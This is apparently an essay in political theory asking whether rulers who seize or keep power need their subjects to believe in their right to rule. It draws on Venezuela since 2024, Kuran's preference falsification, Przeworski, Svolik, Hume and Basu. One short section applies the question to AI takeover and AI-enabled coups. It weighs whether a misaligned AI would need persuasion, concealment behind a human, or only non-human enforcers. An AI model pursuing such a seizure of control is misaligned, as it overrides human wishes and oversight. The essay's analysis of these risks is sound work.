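# Whether Seizing and Holding Power Requires Legitimacy

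## What legitimacy means and who has to accept a ruler

Most social scientists use "legitimacy" to mean the belief, among people subject to a ruler, that the ruler has a right to rule. Political theorists disagree about how much of it a ruler needs, especially one who took power by force or kept it after losing an election. Some hold that force, money and already being in control are enough, while others hold that even a conqueror or a junta has to persuade somebody, if only its own officers, that its rule is rightful.

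Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro is a recent case of people obeying a man they thought had no right to command them. After the presidential election of July 2024, the government-aligned electoral council declared Maduro the winner. *Venezuelans Welcome U.S. Intervention, But Hope for a Rapid Democratic Transition Post-Maduro* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that observers collected and published more than 80 percent of the voting tallies, which gave Maduro 30 percent of the vote and the opposition's Edmundo González 67 percent. Protesters filled the streets. The defence minister promised a crackdown and vowed loyalty to Maduro, according to the US radio station Michigan Public (2024), and Maduro stayed in power. In an August 2025 survey of 1,200 Venezuelans by the research firm Panterra, 63 percent said he was not a legitimate president, according to the Miami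 Herald's *Venezuelans see Maduro weakening, pin hopes on U.S. and Machado, poll finds* (2025).

He was still governing when they said so, and the United States eventually removed him by capturing him on January 3, 2026. Even then, his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president and kept his interior and defence ministers, although 73 percent of respondents in a survey later that month viewed her unfavourably. In October she promised elections but gave no date, as MercoPress reported in *I am the right person* (2026). She was still acting president at the start of December, when she was planning pardons for protesters, according to ABC News' *Delcy Rodríguez says Venezuela will issue pardons in December for protest participants* (2026).

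So Maduro held power for seventeen months even though most Venezuelans didn't think he was the rightful ruler. This doesn't show that he could have done so if nobody had thought it. In the January survey, 17 percent of respondents still called themselves Chavistas, supporters of the socialist movement that Hugo Chávez founded, and some of the men with guns may have been among them. The general question is whose acceptance a ruler needs, what kind, and for how long.

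### Belief in a right to rule, and the right itself

Philosophers, by contrast, mostly use "legitimacy" to mean moral legitimacy, which is actually having the right to rule, whatever anyone believes. Thomas Fossen's *Political Legitimacy as a Problem of Judgment* (2022) describes the usual division of labour, in which social scientists study what happens when people take the authorities to be legitimate and philosophers ask what would make the authorities really so. A ruler can have one kind of legitimacy without the other. Mark Haugaard's *Coercion and legitimacy as sources of power and crisis* (2025) classes authoritarian rule as legitimate in the sociological sense but illegitimate in the moral one.

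People's belief that a ruler has the right to rule can help explain how the ruler holds power, but the right itself cannot. Soldiers who believe in the right will march even if they are mistaken, while a right that no one recognizes has no effect on them. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1922) applied this reasoning to charisma, the exceptional quality that followers see in a prophet or war hero. He gave Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, as an example, while allowing that Smith may have been a sophisticated swindler. This made no difference to Weber's sociological analysis, because what counts is how the followers regard the man.

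Acquiescence is obeying a ruler without believing the ruler is legitimate, out of fear, habit, self-interest or the expectation that others will obey. "Acceptance" covers both belief and acquiescence, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from people switching between the two. Legitimation is what a ruler does to produce belief, such as staging a plebiscite or being crowned by a bishop, whether or not it works.

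The British political theorist David Beetham argues in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991) that defining legitimacy as belief was a disaster for social science. In his view, power is legitimate when it follows established rules, rulers and ruled share beliefs that can justify those rules, and the ruled have publicly expressed consent through their actions. His example is the British electoral system, whose results moved further and further from the share of votes cast. Because the British believe in representation, the system lost legitimacy before the public took much notice. A researcher who only asks people whether they believe in the system will miss this loss and be surprised when they protest.

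That is a good warning about forecasting, but I think belief still plays a causal role. A gap between a ruler's conduct and his subjects' values changes what they do only once some of them notice it and care.

### Why people obey

In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), the political scientist Ian Hurd distinguishes three reasons for obeying a rule: fear of punishment, self-interest, and the belief that one ought to obey it. When studying rulers, it helps to add a fourth, the expectation that everyone else will obey.

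Where fear is the main motive for obeying, Hurd expects enormous spending on surveillance and enforcement, and little compliance when no one is watching.

Payment or dependence secures obedience only as long as the benefits continue. An official who serves for his salary, or because the state controls his housing, will keep comparing the regime with the alternatives and leave when he finds a better one. Payment and fear can be hard to tell apart, since a threatened person also weighs his options. Under Hurd's test, coercion leaves a person worse off than before, while self-interested compliance leaves him better off than any other available choice would, even if someone else has restricted his choices.

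People can obey a ruler they don't love, and who pays them little, because they expect others to obey. Suppose a garrison has a hundred officers who all want the ruler gone. If fewer than thirty refuse an order, the loyal ones arrest them; if thirty or more refuse, the ruler falls. Each officer will obey if he expects to be alone in refusing, but the same officers, with the same opinions, would all refuse if each expected the others to. This is a coordination game, where each person's best choice depends mainly on what they expect others to choose. Such a ruler benefits greatly from keeping people ignorant of each other's views. CSIS reported that in the January 2026 survey of Venezuelans, 73 percent of opposition supporters and 80 percent of independents said they were at best a little comfortable discussing politics with their neighbours.

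A person who believes that a ruler has the right to rule has an internal reason to obey, and so complies even when no one is watching and, up to a point, without pay. Hurd adds that such a person feels no conflict between duty and interest, because the rule has already shaped what he sees as his interests.

People mix these motives, and one can turn into another. Beetham points out that a man who swears an oath purely for advantage may later feel bound by it.

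All four look the same from outside. A soldier may stand at a checkpoint because he fears the firing squad or because he reveres the president. Hurd considers several ways to tell the motives apart and finds a flaw in each. Counting how often people comply doesn't show why they do it, and people who are asked may give flattering or prudent answers. Another way is to watch whether other powerful bodies come to a threatened government's aid. Hurd's example is an army declaring loyalty to the constitution during a crisis, but the generals could be acting out of conviction, for money or from fear. The Venezuelan defence minister's vow could have any of the same motives. Weber had already noted that whole groups may feign loyalty from opportunism, or submit because they are helpless and see no acceptable alternative.

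Polls are an imperfect guide to whether people accept a ruler. *What Venezuelans Think About Their Presidential Election* (2024), published by the opinion outlet CounterPunch, cites an August 9, 2024 finding by the Venezuelan pollster Hinterlaces that 59 percent of respondents said Maduro had won the vote held twelve days earlier. The Miami Herald reported that by early 2025 two in three Venezuelans were telling another pollster that he held the office illegitimately, and that in some telephone surveys up to 90 percent thought he had rigged the election. The published vote tallies make the later figures much more believable. The government was also cracking down on dissent in August 2024, so some of the 59 percent may have given the safe answer instead of their real view. Social scientists call misrepresenting one's views under social or political pressure preference falsification.

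Better evidence of why people obey comes from seeing when they stop. If obedience ends when the secret police withdraw, it rested on fear, and if it ends when salaries stop, it rested on pay. If it collapses overnight on news that one regiment has defected, people had been obeying because they expected others to. These reasons are hard to separate in practice because a falling regime often loses its police, money and regiments in the same week.

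### Whose acceptance

Enforcers are the soldiers, police and officials who carry out a ruler's orders. They come first because every other kind of pressure on the population depends on them. Weber thought that a ruler could be so sure of his staff, and his subjects so helpless, that he could "drop even the pretence of a claim to legitimacy" towards those subjects. His examples were bodyguards and Praetorians, the household troops of the Roman emperors. But he added that the staff still obey their chief on some basis, which affects how the whole structure works. Beetham doubts that a modern ruler can isolate his enforcers from the public, and cites the Shah of Iran, whose army's loyalty gave way in 1979 under repeated mass protest.

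Elites are people outside the chain of command whose cooperation a ruler needs, such as judges, party bosses, clergy and the owners of large businesses. In many pre-modern states, almost no one else's acceptance of the ruler mattered. Beetham writes that ordinary people owed their duties to a local chief, and that what they thought of the central ruler made little difference.

The general population's acceptance matters more to a modern state, which wants taxes, soldiers and competent work from nearly everyone. How much it matters depends on what the ruler wants done. Beetham gives slavery as an example of a system that could do without its subjects' belief, because the masters needed continuous work of no great quality and could replace the workers. The masters produced elaborate justifications to satisfy their own consciences, not to persuade the slaves.

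Foreign governments can recognise a ruler, trade with him, arm his opponents or invade. Oil brings in almost 90 percent of Venezuela's export revenue and about half the government's income, and since January 2026 the United States has controlled its sale. Rodríguez therefore has two audiences, her own movement and the United States, that want to hear opposite things. She has told her movement that Maduro is still the lawful president, CSIS reports, while receiving the director of the CIA. The United States has only acquiesced to her rule, but this has helped her a great deal. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress that such people would not be acceptable in the long term, but that one has to "work with the people currently in charge".

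### Seizing power and holding it

Seizing power takes hours to months, while holding it takes years, and the two may need different things. During a seizure, most people don't know what is happening, have no time to consult each other and can reasonably wait to see who wins. The usurper aims for a fait accompli, a change made before opponents can respond, which they must then accept or make sacrifices to reverse. Over years, the ruler has to recruit new soldiers, collect taxes through bad harvests and stay in power when a rival offers the army more.

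Weber held that material interest alone can bind a staff to its chief in exceptional and temporary cases, but that the arrangement is otherwise relatively unstable. Hurd similarly argues that legitimacy takes more resources than coercion in the short run and fewer in the long run, and that each use of force makes people less likely to comply without force next time. If they are right, a ruler could take power without anyone considering it legitimate, but later need some people to consider it legitimate in order to keep it. We could then learn little from a successful coup about whether the regime would need legitimacy ten years later.

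Maduro's case is about holding power rather than seizing it, because he was already president in July 2024 and controlled the army and the ministries.

### The rival claims

Stated loosely, both sides are hard to refute. More exactly, there are four claims, running from the strongest version of the case for force to the strongest version of the case for legitimacy:

- No one need believe. Fear, pay and the expectation that others will obey can carry a ruler indefinitely, and belief adds nothing that he could not get by other means.
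- Belief is useful but not necessary. A ruler without it can last, but he pays more for enforcement and gets worse work out of people.
- The enforcers, and perhaps some elites, must believe. Everyone else need only acquiesce.
- Most subjects must believe, or the ruler will fall.

Each of these claims can be about seizing power or about holding it, though hardly anyone defends the last one as a claim about seizing power. The political scientists Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom, whom Hurd quotes, are close to the second. They hold that control is possible without legitimacy, but that its absence "imposes heavy costs on the controllers". In his remarks on bodyguards, Weber leans towards the third.

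Venezuela is evidence against the fourth claim, at least over a year or two. It does little to show which of the other three is right, because the second and third differ over what officers think, and no one has polled the officer corps.

The claim that rulers need legitimacy can also be made true by definition. If any obedience counts as legitimacy, then every ruler who lasts is legitimate, every ruler who falls had lost legitimacy, and no coup or conquest could count against the claim. Beetham complains that many political scientists do something like this when they equate legitimacy with the stability it is supposed to produce. The claim that no ruler survives without acceptance has the same defect. Acceptance includes the acquiescence of terrified people, so even someone who thinks power rests on force alone would agree with it.

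Explanations based on self-interest can have the same problem. If a soldier who dies for his king counts as pursuing his own interests because he wanted to honour the king, then self-interest explains everything and belief is never needed. Hurd objects that no behaviour could contradict a hypothesis that defines self-interest this way. Xavier Marquez (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Legitimacy*, would replace the concept of legitimacy with more precise accounts of why people obey. Those who keep the concept can avoid the problem by looking for evidence of belief that is separate from the obedience it is meant to explain.

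### Why the question matters for AI

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize control over humanity's future against human wishes. In an AI-enabled coup, a person or small group seizes power using AI in place of human supporters.

A human usurper can often gain some legitimacy from an office, a party or a family name. A misaligned AI acting openly would probably start with almost none. If a ruler needs most subjects to believe in its legitimacy, this is a serious obstacle, and the AI would have to persuade vast numbers of people or stay hidden behind someone they already accept. If only the enforcers must believe in it, the obstacle lasts as long as the enforcers are human. If no one has to believe in it, people's hostility to being ruled by a machine protects them only if they can turn it into effective resistance.

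## The case that force, resources and accomplished facts suffice

People who think that force and money are enough argue that a ruler doesn't need his subjects to believe in his right to rule, even if some of them do. On their view, he stays in power as long as he can punish disobedience, pay his soldiers and keep his opponents from acting together, and he falls when he can't do one of them. No single theorist has set out the whole case. It has grown out of a criticism of the concept of legitimacy, a model of why unhappy people don't protest, and separate work on ruling cliques, oil money and violence.

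### Naming the mechanism

Journalists and academics use legitimacy to explain why governments last, how well they function and why they collapse. Marquez objects to treating legitimacy as a cause, though he accepts that the word may help people make sense of politics in ordinary conversation.

Suppose three historians each write that a king survived a famine because his subjects considered him legitimate. Asked for details, one says the peasants thought God had chosen him. Another says each baron expected the others to stay loyal, so none dared to rebel. The third says the king had opened his granaries in past famines and people were counting on him to do it again. These explanations imply different threats to the king. An excommunication would endanger him if his support depended on the belief that God had chosen him, but it might not if people supported him because they expected grain.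 News that one baron had raised an army would matter most if the barons were loyal only because they expected each other to be.

Marquez argues that explanations by legitimacy generally seem to explain something only because they conceal quite different, often mutually inconsistent accounts of how rulers obtain obedience. Once a historian has identified what made people obey a king, adding that the king was legitimate tells us nothing more, so Marquez would replace the concept of legitimacy.

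This argument shifts the burden of proof. Anyone who says that a ruler survived because he was legitimate has to show that people believed in his right to rule, and that they would have behaved differently if they had merely been afraid, well paid or unsure of each other. The argument doesn't yet show that force is enough, because belief in a right to rule could itself be one of the mechanisms, as it is for the peasants who think God chose the king.

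Marquez also concludes that Western ideas of legitimacy are irrelevant in the vast majority of historical cases. Farley's *Aztec Legitimacy* reproduces a passage in which Marquez draws this conclusion from how the Mexica, the people who ruled the Aztec empire, greeted a new ruler. They begged him to behave well, because from the moment they chose him he was "already our lord, our executioner and our enemy". That is a lot to conclude from one speech. The Mexica could have thought their ruler dangerous and still believed that he had every right to command them, much as people have thought of gods.

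The political scientist Rosemary O'Kane made a related criticism of Beetham's account of legitimacy as a matter of rules, shared beliefs and public consent. She argued that this concept is difficult and sometimes impossible to apply to real governments, and can mislead anyone trying to explain why they break down. She proposed looking instead at how people experience the government's behaviour and at their capacity for collective action. If a government seizes its farmers' grain, for example, the seizure explains why they are angry, but whether they act on that anger depends on whether they have a union, a church or a road to the next village.

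### How discontent can be widespread and harmless

In September 1977 the CIA studied Iran and judged the Shah's position to be very secure. Sixteen months later he had fled. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the movement against him from exile, was still telling close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) argues that so many well-informed people with so much at stake were wrong because Iranians had been hiding what they thought, even from each other.

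His theory belongs to a family of models that, as Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don’t Tell Us*, recounts, goes back to Mark Granovetter and Thomas Schelling. Each person in these models has a threshold, which is the number of other people who must already be protesting before he will join. Take three towns with ten people in each:

| Town | Thresholds | Average threshold | People who end up protesting |
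|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| B | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |
| C | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

In town A, the person with a threshold of 0 goes out whatever anyone else does. The person with a threshold of 1 joins him, the two of them bring out the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten are in the square. In town B, that second person is slightly more cautious and waits for two protesters instead of one, so the first protests alone until he gives up or the police take him away. The people of town C are by far the most willing to protest, since each would go out as soon as one other person did, but the square stays empty because nobody is willing to go first.

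All ten people in town B could hate the government. If they all protested together, none of them would regret it, because each would see nine others. They don't know this, because each of them has been careful to look loyal. A false rumour that two people were already protesting would bring out both people with a threshold of 2. They would join the lone protester, and those three would bring out everyone else.

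In town A, the ruler can prevent the whole uprising by locking up the one person with a threshold of 0 the night before. He doesn't have to change what the other nine think of him.

Kuran derives the thresholds from two motives. People get rewards and punishments for the side they publicly take, and supporting a side pays better the more supporters it has. They also suffer for professing what they don't believe. Let *x* be a person's private preference, from 0 if he entirely favours the government to 1 if he entirely favours the opposition, and let *S* be the share of the public that he expects to support the opposition. He sides with the opposition when

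*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*)

Here *F* and *f* are what he gains socially by backing the opposition and the government, respectively, and *N* is the satisfaction of being honest, which is greater the closer his public position is to his private one. Kuran deliberately leaves out how much better the person's life would be under a new government, because one person among millions can't affect who wins and so has no reason to count it. Influence does vary, though, and a lieutenant stationed in the capital has more of it than a peasant in a remote district.

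The country is at rest when the share of people supporting the opposition equals the share that everyone expected, which can happen at several levels of support. In one of Kuran's examples, nobody openly opposes the government and this is stable, but if people come to expect an opposition of more than 20 percent, support for it will climb to 100 percent. In another, the tipping point is 50 percent and support climbs only to 80 percent. Kuran measures how explosive a country is by subtracting the rise in expected opposition needed to start the climb from the rise in actual opposition that would follow, which gives 0.8 for the first country and 0.3 for the second. To an observer, both populations would appear to support their governments unanimously.

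Kuran then makes the first country more discontented, until a fifth of its people entirely favour the opposition in private. The tipping point falls from 20 to 15 percent, but still nobody moves. He concludes that growing private discontent can prepare the ground for a revolution but can't start one by itself. A change in what people expect of each other can start one if the ground is ready. A large enough change in rewards and punishments can both prepare the ground and start the revolution.

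He cites as historical support Snyder and Tilly's finding that collective violence in France between 1830 and 1960 was uncorrelated with mass discontent. This counts against the idea that misery automatically leads to revolt, though most collective violence isn't an attempt at revolution.

### What people could choose instead

Kuran writes mostly about ordinary citizens, while the political scientist Adam Przeworski looks at the ruling group. In *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy*, written soon after the Iranian revolution, he argues that a loss of legitimacy is not enough to bring down an authoritarian regime, and that the regime will liberalize only if the ruling group openly splits.

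He asks the reader to imagine a minister deciding whether to join a move against the hard-liners that needs *k* people to succeed. If the minister moves and too few others do, he is likely to suffer for it. If he moves and enough others do, he is on the winning side and can expect a reward. Staying put is the right choice if the move fails and a bad mistake if it succeeds. So he may want exactly the same things in March as in January and yet do the opposite, because he has changed his mind about what his colleagues will do. (Plotters in a coup face a similar problem.)

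Przeworski therefore suggests that signals of a coming split matter most at the outset. The founder of the regime may be dying without an agreed successor, an economic crisis may be approaching, or there may be a rumour that somebody is about to move. He includes a loss of legitimacy among these signals, but only if it is visible, as in mass unrest. When people fill the streets, the minister learns that his colleagues may be about to desert and that he had better not be last, but his calculation stays the same if a million people silently stop believing in the ruler.

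Przeworski has also questioned the assumption, common to threshold models, that people judge a regime's chances by the size of the opposition. In *Formal Models of Authoritarian Regimes* (2022), he recalls that most people in Communist Poland opposed the regime but nobody believed the Soviet army would let it fall. Poles put up with the regime for lack of an alternative, and the size of the opposition began to matter only when it became clear that the Soviets could not or would not intervene.

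Together these arguments imply that a regime is in danger when an organized group is able to take over and people have reason to think it might succeed. A government that everyone hates may be quite safe if it has no such rival, and even one that people tolerate may fall if its rival is well organized.

Accomplished facts make a usurper harder to resist. Once he has jailed or exiled the old leaders and put his own men in the ministries, people who still believe in the old government have nobody to take orders from. They can either organize a new opposition, which is slow and dangerous, or carry on working under the new government. States that seize a strip of land and dare the neighbour to retake it rely on something similar, and so do armies in civil wars. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas has argued that civilians in these wars tend to cooperate with whichever side controls their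 village.

Przeworski doubts that going to work on Monday requires political beliefs of any kind. He describes a visit to the University of Havana, where a friend asked the dean of economics whether she believed what Marx wrote in *Capital*. She looked at him blankly and replied, "It is in the program, so I teach it."

Adam Przeworski only partly supports the case for force. In 2006 he and Jennifer Gandhi wrote that dictators are dictators because they cannot win elections. He now says he was wrong, since some autocracies must at times have had widespread support. He also complains that formal models focus on repression and propaganda and leave out rulers who deliver rising incomes or public order. If he is right, a dictator's long survival is poor evidence that force was enough, because the dictator's subjects may have been fairly content.

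### Money without taxpayers

Most governments depend on taxes, and collecting them takes a good deal of cooperation. Millions of people have to work in the open, keep records and declare roughly what they earn, and inspectors can check only a few of them. A ruler whose subjects despise him can still tax them, but he will collect less and spend more to do it.

Oil revenue can free a ruler from depending on taxpayers. Suppose he needs $10 billion a year for his army, police and civil service. If he raises it from shopkeepers and wage earners and half of them start hiding their income, he is short roughly $5 billion and may be unable to pay his soldiers. If he gets it from an oilfield, he needs a few thousand workers, a pipeline, a port, troops to guard them and a foreign buyer. The shopkeepers can still refuse to pay taxes, but he doesn't need their money. Diamonds, copper, foreign aid and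 rent for a military base can serve the same purpose. Political scientists call a state that relies on such income a rentier state.

The money also lets the ruler make people depend on him. In a poor country where the state is the main employer, anyone who joins a protest risks his job and his family's jobs. In Kuran's terms, the ruler is raising *f*, the gain from publicly supporting the government.

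Resource income reduces the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs, but it gives those people more power over him. A strike by a few thousand oil workers can cost him as much as tax evasion by millions of shopkeepers. Foreign buyers also gain leverage, as Delcy Rodríguez has found since the United States took control of Venezuela's oil sales. The ruler must also divide the money among his supporters, and whatever he gives his cronies can't go to the secret police. The argument from resources therefore explains well how a ruler can ignore the general public, but it does little to explain how he keeps the loyalty of the people he still needs, such as the men guarding the pipeline.

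### Violence as the final arbiter

The political scientist Milan Svolik points out that a dictatorship has no independent authority, such as the courts in a democracy, that can enforce agreements among the dictator, his allies, and the soldiers and police who carry out repression. If a dictator promises his generals a share of power and then starts arresting them, they can submit, flee or fight. Violence therefore ultimately decides political conflicts in a dictatorship, even in years when nobody fires a shot, because everyone considers who would win a fight when they bargain.

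For Svolik, this limits what formal institutions can do in such a country. A party rule that the leader must retire after ten years will hold as long as the people who could break it by force expect to lose if they try. Once they no longer expect to lose, the rule stops restraining them. Likewise, a successor's claim to be the rightful leader helps him only to the extent that armed men act on it.

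Protest from below also brings down these regimes less often than Kuran's examples might suggest. *Formal Models of Authoritarian Regimes* cites Svolik's work for the estimate that mass protests bring down only about one in eight of the authoritarian regimes that collapse. Przeworski's earlier paper held that most dictatorships had fallen only through defeat in a civil or foreign war, because when a cohesive ruling group faces popular unrest, the outcome depends on physical strength.

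Kuran reports that the economist Gordon Tullock remarked in 1987 that even very badly run states usually last indefinitely if the people at the top stick together. Tullock gave Albania and North Korea as examples. Albania's communists lost power within five years, but North Korea's still rule.

### Do thresholds depend on belief?

Someone who thinks rulers need legitimacy can accept nearly all of this and ask where the thresholds come from. A devout man who believes God appointed the king will need to see a very large crowd before he joins it, if he joins at all. An officer who thinks the president stole an election may refuse an order after seeing a single colleague do so. Organizing an opposition also takes belief, since people have to agree on whom to follow and why to take the risk.

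Kuran's own model gives this objection some support, because it includes private preferences. In another of his examples, private opinion favours the government enough that even if everyone expected 70 percent of the country to side with the opposition, only 20 percent would, and the movement would shrink to nothing. No rumour, however large, could start a revolution in that example. Kuran also uses private preferences to explain why some of the Shah's supporters held out at great risk even after his fall. Tullock's theory of revolution, in which people respond only to personal gain and loss, implies that those supporters should have changed sides as soon as they stood to gain by it.

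Political scientists may also be able to measure the relevant attitudes. *Critical Responsiveness*, a paper in political theory, argues that they can measure how far a government responds to its subjects' values, and that such measurements may help explain or predict events to the extent that they track subjects' belief that the government is legitimate.

Defenders of the case for force have two replies. The simpler is that privately preferring a government differs from believing it has a right to rule. People may also prefer it because it pays their pensions or because they fear what would replace it, and Kuran's *x* includes preferences held for any of these reasons. Showing that private opinion matters therefore doesn't show that legitimacy matters.

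The other reply is that a ruler can outbid belief. Consider someone who completely opposes the government, so that *x* = 1. Rearranging Kuran's formula, he will join the opposition only when

*N*(1) − *N*(0) > *f*(1 − *S*) − *F*(*S*)

The left side is what honesty is worth to him, and the right side is how much better off he is, in rewards and safety, if he keeps pretending. If the ruler can keep the right side larger for nearly everyone, their beliefs will never show in their behaviour, however strong those beliefs are. The left side is smaller for someone who half believes in the ruler, so a smaller bribe or threat will do.

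This reply seems right as far as it goes. It shows how a ruler could manage without legitimacy, but also why legitimacy would be worth having, since he doesn't have to pay or frighten believers as much. It therefore supports the claim that belief is useful but not necessary, and conflicts with the stronger claim some people want to defend, that belief adds nothing.

Another problem with the formula is that *f* depends on how many other people support the government, because people carry out the punishments. If everyone expects the police to desert, the threat of arrest is empty. The ruler's force depends on what people expect the enforcers to do. The hardest question for this side of the debate is why the enforcers themselves keep obeying.

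### What the view predicts

If force, money and expectations keep rulers in power, deeply unpopular governments should often last for decades. They should fall soon after one of those supports weakens, such as through a lost war, an empty treasury, a split at the top or the departure of a foreign protector, even if public opinion of them has not changed for years. If rulers instead need most subjects to believe in their legitimacy, that belief should decline first and the government should weaken as it does.

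The view also predicts that popular rulers will sometimes fall. A president whom most people consider rightful can lose power overnight if a rival controls the barracks and the president's supporters cannot act together.

Kuran also predicts that every new revolutionary government will set about repressing and indoctrinating its subjects, even those who had put themselves in danger to bring it to power. This would be strange if sincere support made a government secure. He thinks the new leaders act this way because they have just watched the old regime's support vanish and fear that theirs could vanish as quickly.

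His best-known prediction, that revolutions will surprise everyone, is harder to use as a test. Nobody can observe thresholds directly, and if a researcher infers them from what happened, some set of thresholds will fit any outcome. The researcher would conclude that a government had been near its tipping point from the fact that it fell, which is as circular as claiming that every fallen ruler had lost his legitimacy. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) reports experiments with a computer simulation of Kuran's theory, designed to test its explanation of why such cascades are possible but rare. Simulations can show whether the theory is consistent, but they can't show what thresholds Iranians had in 1978. The predictions about wars, treasuries and foreign protectors make better tests, because a researcher can date those events without first knowing whether the government fell.

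## The case that every ruler needs acceptance

A king who had to fight all his subjects at once would lose. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume found it surprising that the many let the few govern them so easily. He reasoned that because the governed always have force on their side, only opinion can support their governors. He thought this was as true of military despotisms as of free governments.

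Hume's best example is the soldiers who enforce a ruler's orders. A sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects "like brute beasts", but he had to lead his Mamluks, the slave-soldiers who formed his army, "like men, by their opinion". A Roman emperor had to lead his Praetorians the same way.

What Hume calls opinion includes both belief in a right to rule and opinion of interest, the sense that government is to everyone's advantage and that the present one is as good as any that could easily replace it. A merchant who considers the king a usurper but expects a civil war if he falls supports him out of opinion of interest. In the terms used here, the merchant acquiesces. Hume adds that opinion of interest makes a government very secure if people generally hold it, or even if only those with the weapons do.

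Hume doesn't count private rewards or fear as opinion, and he denies that either can found a government. People look to a magistrate for favours only if they think he has authority or soon will. A tyrant whose only authority came from fear could frighten only the people he could physically overpower himself. Any further power must rest "either on our own opinion, or on the presumed opinion of others".

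That last phrase is a large concession, because people can presume wrongly. Soldiers who each think the rest are loyal will obey a ruler whom none of them wants, as in Kuran's account of hidden discontent. Hume has shown that a ruler depends on what people think, including what they believe about each other, but not that anyone must think the ruler rightful.

### Withdrawing obedience

Two centuries before Hume, a French law student named La Boétie went further, arguing that subjects could free themselves from a tyrant without fighting him. His *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* points out that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so he relies on his subjects to spy on and beat one another. In Harry Kurz's 1942 English translation, La Boétie tells them, "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed."

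La Boétie claimed that people are free as soon as they resolve to stop serving their ruler. This is true if the whole nation resolves at once, but a person who does it alone goes to prison. He saw that one man can't cow a million, and concluded that the million must not want to be free. He overlooked the possibility that each of them was afraid of the others.

He also offers better explanations, including habit. The first generation submits because it is forced to, but its children, who have known nothing else, obey willingly. Eventually people believe their masters own them by right, because things have always been that way. On this account, a conqueror could start with force alone and gain something like legitimacy if he or his heirs held power long enough.

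La Boétie, the classic advocate of withdrawing obedience, also explains much of that obedience by profit, which he calls the mainspring of tyranny. Five or six men have the tyrant's ear, six hundred profit under them, and under those are six thousand who run the provinces and the finances. In all, he argues, almost as many people gain from tyranny as would gain from liberty. He thinks these people protect a tyrant more than palace guards do, since guards had killed more Roman emperors than they had saved.

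### Who makes the enforcers obey

Hume's remark about the tyrant's fists is an early version of a regress argument. A ruler can personally overpower very few people, so he needs enforcers to coerce the rest. If they obey only because someone coerces them, he needs more enforcers to do that, and those need coercing too. He has a finite number of people, so someone in the chain must be enforcing for a reason other than coercion.

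The argument is sound, but it may require very few people who obey for reasons other than force. If a million subjects all need compelling and one enforcer can compel fifty people, the ruler needs 20,000 enforcers, another 400 to compel them, and 8 to compel the 400. He can't overpower the last eight, so they must have some other reason to obey him. Eight is close to La Boétie's five or six.

A ratio of one supervisor to fifty enforcers overstates the ruler's power, because fifty armed soldiers are much harder to compel than fifty farmers. If each supervisor can compel only five enforcers, the ruler needs about 5,000 supervisors, though still only six or seven at the top.

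The people closest to a ruler can obey him for money. The economist Myerson (2019) argues that anyone competing for power, under any political system, needs the active and voluntary support of many individuals, who expect a reward if he wins. A leader therefore needs above all a reputation for giving supporters the rewards he owes them. His supporters' shared expectations limit what he can do, and Myerson compares them to an informal personal constitution. These expectations protect the supporters but might do nothing for the rest of the population. They can also break down. La Boétie observed that tyrants often ruined the favourites they had enriched, and that favourites who saw this coming often killed the tyrant.

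They can also obey out of fear of each other. Each of the eight may expect the other seven to arrest him if he refuses an order. The eight then coerce one another, and none of them has to want the ruler. *Conventions Morals and Strategy* (2021) gives the example of a driver who keeps to the speed limit because he fears the traffic police, who punish speeding because they fear punishment themselves.

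The economist Kaushik Basu (1986), in *One Kind of Power*, shows how far this can go. Let *n* be what a person gains by refusing to cooperate with the ruler, *k* the harm the ruler does him in return, and *d* the harm he suffers when other people shun him. He cooperates if

*n* < *k* + *d*

If *d* is large enough, he cooperates even when *k* is zero and the ruler never punishes anyone. People would shun him if he refused, because Basu counts dealing with a disloyal person as disloyalty, so anyone who didn't shun him would risk being shunned too.

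Basu builds this into a small economy, which might work like this with three people. A baker owns ten units of bread, another person owns ten of wine, and the third owns ten of firewood. Each person's welfare is the product of the amounts of the three goods he consumes, so it is zero if he lacks any of them. Left alone, they trade until each has 3⅓ units of every good and a welfare of about 37. Now a king demands one unit from each of them. If they all pay, each consumes three units of every good and has a welfare of 27. The baker pays because if he alone refuses, nobody will trade with him, and he will have ten units of bread but no wine or firewood, which gives him a welfare of zero.

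The others' threat to shun the baker if he refuses to pay is also believable. If the wine seller traded with him anyway, the wine seller would be disloyal too and would expect to lose the firewood seller's business. He would end up with zero and the king's displeasure, whereas if he shunned the baker he would get zero without the displeasure. Even the mildest displeasure is therefore enough to make him shun the baker. Basu remarks that there need not be a king at all, since people could go on wasting one unit each as a ritual.

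In a further version, Basu adds a second province whose people do not want to buy anything from the first. They look brave because they refuse to pay the king, though they may mind his displeasure more than the people who fawn on him do. An observer could therefore learn little about who supports the king by watching who obeys him.

In the model, refusing does a person unusually great harm, because someone who can't get one good is as badly off as if he had nothing. By contrast, a real officer who refuses an order may have friends who will hide him. Everyone in the model would gain if they all agreed to stop paying. Basu suggests that they don't because anyone who tried to organize this would count as disloyal. He adds that if the king demanded two units instead of one, people might start to doubt each other's loyalty and end up paying nothing.

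Still, the circle is enough to answer the stronger forms of the regress argument. A ruler can't physically force everyone, so some people must act on what they want, expect or believe. Hope of payment and fear of colleagues are sufficient motives, and neither requires legitimacy. But Basu doesn't explain how the shared expectation begins. When a usurper first takes power, an officer has little reason to think his colleagues will punish disloyalty to the new ruler. A recognized title could help even among officers who don't believe in it, by indicating whom the others will probably obey.

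### Power and violence

In *Reflections on Violence*, the philosopher Hannah Arendt (1969) reserves the word power for what people have when they act together, so power in this sense always needs numbers. Violence, as she uses the word, relies on implements, and a robber with a knife can get instant obedience from his victim without anybody's help. She rejects the idea that violence is the ultimate form of power.

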